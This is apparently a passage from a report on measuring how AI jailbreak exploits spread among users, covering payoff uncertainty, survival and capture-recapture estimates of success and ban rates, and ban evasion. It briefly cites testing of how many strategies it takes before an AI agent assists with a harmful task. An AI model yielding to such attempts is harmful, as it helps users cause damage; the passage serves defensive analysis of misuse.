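For catastrophic misuse, population models are still useful for estimating the number of attempts, but not for deciding how many are acceptable. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, whereas an imitation model can estimate how that number would grow if an exploit became popular. When one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, even fast patching may come too late, so the developer has to make success unlikely for even the most persistent individual.

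### Can anyone measure the payoffs?

Even moderate uncertainty can make a payoff calculation useless. Suppose a developer knows that the exploit's output is worth 10, the effort costs 1 and plain use yields 1. The developer estimates the chance of success at 40 to 60 percent, the chance of a sanction at 1 to 4 percent and the loss from a sanction at 20 to 80. The exploit's advantage over plain use could then be anywhere from −1.2 to 3.8, so the developer can't tell whether the exploit will spread.

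Developers could narrow these ranges with data that they hold or could collect.

| What to measure | What it helps to estimate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time or attempts before the first success | Effort and chance of success | Some people give up |
| Reuse of known exploits | The exploit's share | Detectors miss altered versions |
| Ban rate | Chance of a sanction | Nobody knows how many users went undetected |
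| Return after a ban | Loss from a sanction | Returning users may look like new ones |

Users who give up pose the same problem as patients who leave a medical study early, which researchers often handle with the Kaplan-Meier estimator. Say 100 people try to get past a filter. Twenty succeed on the first attempt, 30 give up, and 10 of the remaining 50 succeed on the second. A success rate of 30 percent for two attempts would be misleading, because 30 people never made a second attempt. The estimator multiplies the chances of failing each attempt, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives a 36 percent chance of success within two attempts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses it to estimate how many strategies testers need to try before an AI agent assists with a harmful task. With real users, the result will be too high if those who gave up were less skilled than those who continued.

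To estimate the ban rate, the developer needs to know roughly how many exploit users it has missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked animals appear in a second catch. A developer could do the same with two independent detectors. If one flags 200 accounts, the other flags 150 and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 150/30 = 1,000. Banning all 320 flagged accounts would then be a ban rate of 32 percent. If both detectors tend to catch the same careless users, the true total is higher than this estimate and the ban rate is lower.

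A ban is a smaller loss if users can easily get round it. Suppose users lose 50 if they are banned for good, but 60 percent of banned users come back and lose only 5. The average loss is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23. In the earlier example, plain use was better when the expected loss exceeded 3, so the necessary chance of a sanction rises from 6 to 13 percent.

If the exploit's log odds are rising, it is gaining on plain use, but the rise doesn't show how large its payoff advantage is or whether users are copying each other or responding to a common cause. A randomized experiment would measure the advantage. Suppose the developer raises the expected sanction by 1 in randomly chosen groups, and the log odds there rise by 0.15 a week instead of the usual 0.35. Each unit of payoff then adds 0.2 a week to the growth, so the exploit's original advantage was 0.35/0.2 = 1.75, and raising the expected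 sanction by more than 1.75 should reverse the spread. This works only if users notice the higher risk and the groups have little contact.

Outsiders can read what people post and test exploits on their own accounts, which gives them a rough idea of how much effort an exploit takes and how often it works. They can't see how many people try an exploit, how many of them the developer bans, or how many return. The developer can't see what people do with an answer or whether a user who disappeared has moved to a rival. No one can directly observe what the output is worth to a user, although the time people spend before giving up is a clue. If a developer published its estimates of exploit use, bans and returns, outsiders could check whether its sanctions are large enough to matter.
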